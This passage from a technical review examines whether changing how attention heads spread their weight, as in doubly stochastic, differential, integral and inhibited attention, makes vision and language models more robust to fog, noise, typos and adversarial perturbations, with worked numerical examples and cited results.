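| | Doubly stochastic | 88.0 | 67.2 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 65.0 | 33.5 | 52.0 |
| | Doubly stochastic | 59.2 | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 77.0 | 63.0 | 73.0 |
| | Doubly stochastic | 75.3 | 63.5 | 75.2 |

The conclusion rests on how much of its accuracy on clean images each model kept. When only the test images were foggy, the doubly stochastic model kept slightly more than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 (76.4% against 75.6%) and Imagenette (84.3% against 81.8%), but less on CIFAR-100 (49.0% against 51.5%). Its advantage was clearer when the training images were foggy too. This suggests that it learns better from foggy images, which is different from coping with damage it didn't see in training.

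Even these differences may have little to do with attention, because the researchers tuned each model separately and the models ended up different sizes. On Imagenette, the doubly stochastic model was twice as wide as the ordinary one and had MLPs eight times as wide. On CIFAR-10, it had eight heads instead of 12. The two models had the same width and number of heads only on CIFAR-100, where ordinary attention was more accurate in every condition. Training length also varied between attention types, and the researchers trained each configuration once.

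Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues switched to fog after finding little difference between the attention types with Gaussian noise. If wider attention helped by averaging out independent errors, its benefit should have been easier to see with noise than with fog.

### Focused heads that cover the image together

Heads can also differ by each concentrating on its own region. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) encourage this in DINOv2, a method that trains a student network to match a teacher network without labelled images. They pick a random box in each picture and find the five of the last layer's 16 heads that attend to it most. They then switch off the other heads in that layer and train the student to match the teacher's output for the box alone. In a second task, the five heads that attend most to the area outside the box must match the teacher's output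 for the picture with the box masked.

Individual heads became narrower, but together they still covered the image. Their average normalised entropy fell from 0.88 to 0.75, while the entropy of their averaged attention only fell from 0.93 to 0.92. A typical head went from using roughly 106 of the 196 patches to about 52, which is still far more diffuse than head A.

The new training helped the model locate objects. Without further training for the task, the overlap between its outlines and the true ones rose from 63.7% to 67.3% on one data set and from 58.1% to 60.7% on another. Classification accuracy with a simple classifier on top fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8%. These tests all used undamaged images, so they can't show whether the model is more robust.

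The closest result comes from testing on a different data set. When Nozawa and colleagues continued training an existing model on ImageNet in the ordinary way, its overlap score on PASCAL VOC fell from 55.5% to 53.1%. With their added losses, the score was 55.7%. This suggests better transfer to other pictures, but those pictures had no added noise or blur.

Whether such heads would protect a model probably depends on where the damage is. If something covered one corner of a picture, heads that concentrate on other regions would be largely unaffected. But noise over the whole picture would reach every head, and each would have only about half as many patches to average over.

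Narrower attention may also help when an image's background is misleading. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) computes the usual softmax weights and a second set, "softmin", that is largest for the patches with the lowest scores. It subtracts a multiple of the second set from the first, replaces negative results with a tiny positive number, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the multiple is 1, head A puts almost all its attention on token 2, because every other token has more softmin weight than softmax weight. Head B doesn't change, since its two sets of weights are equal.

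They trained image models from scratch with this formula and report that the models attended more to the object in the picture, relied less on shortcuts such as background features, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. This resembles the results on irrelevant text, where accuracy often rose when researchers kept certain heads from attending to the irrelevant part. In both cases, the useful information is intact and the model has to select it.

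Mao and colleagues used a milder version of the same idea. They multiply each attention score by a learned number that depends only on the positions of the two patches, so the model can give less weight to unhelpful pairs. Doing this in ten layers of their small model raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 34.8% to 35.3%.

### Attention "noise" in language models

Several language model designs are meant to remove noise from attention, but "noise" here mostly refers to attention to uninformative tokens, such as punctuation or the marker at the start of a text. A model can have less of this noise and still be just as sensitive to typos.

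The Differential Transformer (2024) computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a learned multiple λ of the second from the first:

weights = softmax₁ − λ softmax₂

Suppose the first set of attention weights has 0.55 on token 2 and 0.05 on each of nine other tokens, the second has 0.1 on each of the ten, and λ is 0.5. Subtracting λ times the second set from the first leaves 0.50 on token 2 and 0 on the rest. This removes what the two sets have in common, much as a differential amplifier removes interference that reaches both of its inputs.

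*Integral Transformer* reports that this widens attention, although one would expect the opposite. Among the small models it compares, the ordinary transformer had the lowest attention entropy, and the Differential Transformer had among the highest. The loss of the attention sink could explain much of the difference, since a head like E looks focused only because of its sink. In the Differential Transformer, 41% of the weights on the starting marker were negative. Negative weights also make entropy harder to interpret, since it is defined for shares between 0 and 1.

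*Integral Transformer* proposes a gentler method that treats noise as random variation in the attention scores. Each head therefore computes several sets of scores, up to eight, and averages them before the softmax. If the errors in eight sets were independent, averaging would reduce them to about 35% of their size. But a typo feeds the same damaged vector into all eight, so their errors are probably correlated. Each set also uses only an eighth of the head's usual number of dimensions, which may make its scores less reliable.

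The benefits so far are on clean text. Over eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, models with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 47.2% with ordinary attention, 47.6% with Differential attention and 48.9% with Integral attention. The Differential and Integral models used their new attention only in the upper half of the layers. Smaller models averaged 39.0% with Integral attention only in the lower half, compared with 39.8% with ordinary attention throughout. Since the heads that join the pieces of a misspelt word seem to lie mostly in early layers, it would be worth testing whether changing attention there also makes models worse at reading typos.

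Subtraction may suppress distraction, but it could also make a model less stable when damage to the input affects the two sets of weights differently. Suppose the damage raises a token's weight by 0.02 in both sets. With λ at 0.5, the final weight changes by only 0.01. But if the damage raises the weight in one set and lowers it by the same amount in the other, the final weight changes by 0.03, more than in either set alone. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proves that the design can amplify small changes in this way, and argues that training tends to produce the unfavourable case. It also finds that stacking layers can cancel some of the effect.

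### Guiding attention around typos

LEA, a 2023 method cited by Tsuji and colleagues, directly addresses typos. Almagro and colleagues designed it for models that judge how similar two sentences are, and it adds a lexical bias to attention. A bias based on spelling could help a head find a misspelt target. Suppose a typo lowers the score of head A's target by 3, so that its weight falls from 0.91 to 0.33. If the misspelt word still resembles the right one closely enough for the bias to add 2 to its score, the weight recovers to 0.79, and the head is robust because it has stayed focused on the right word.

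Steering attention away from the damaged word is riskier. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), the fragments of corrupted words attract an unusual amount of attention, as if they were new attention sinks. Suppressing attention to the fragments lowered scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems by up to 0.31, presumably 31 percentage points. The models evidently still relied on information in the fragments. The suppression was applied to existing models, so the result doesn't show how a model trained with such a limit from the start would perform.

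Training on corrupted text can improve robustness without a new attention formula. Issam and colleagues fine-tuned translation models on grammatical errors, and the models recovered most of their lost quality while their heads attended to much the same kinds of words. Any test of a new design on corrupted text therefore has to train the ordinary model on the same data.

Nielsen and colleagues' language models come closest to such a test, because both designs were trained on clean text and the one with reshaped attention performed better on damaged words. However, their method changes which tokens a head averages over, not just how many.

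### Separating spread, distance and overlap

None of the main training methods changes only the spread of attention. In the table, "overlap" means how much different tokens, or different heads, attend to the same places.

| Method | Spread of attention | Distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local windows | Limited by the window | Shorter | Lower between patches in different windows |
| Pooling over neighbours | Wider around important patches | More information from nearby patches | Not clear for pooling alone |
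| Diversification loss | Not directly controlled | Often shorter, as patches attend to themselves | Lower |
| Doubly stochastic attention | Wider where tokens share a target | Not restricted | Usually lower |
| Heads trained on separate regions | Narrower | Not controlled | Lower between heads |
| Differential attention | Higher entropy, partly from losing the sink | Not controlled | Lower where tokens shared the sink |

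The diversification loss gives the best evidence that overlap matters for robustness, since it improved results on damaged images and barely changed accuracy on clean ones. But more patches also attended to themselves, so the improvement may have come from each patch keeping its own information rather than from the variety of targets. Pooling gives the best evidence for averaging, but the averaging happens before the heads attend.

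A cleaner experiment would train several copies of a model that differ only in a constant multiplying all attention scores. For example, halving head A's scores would lower its weight on token 2 from 0.91 to 0.51 without changing its target. The copies would need equal training and similar clean accuracy, and researchers would have to check that overlap and distance stayed about the same. Yudin and colleagues came close to this with their penalty on attention weights, but the penalty pushed heads toward either extreme, so they did not compare focused models with diffuse ones.
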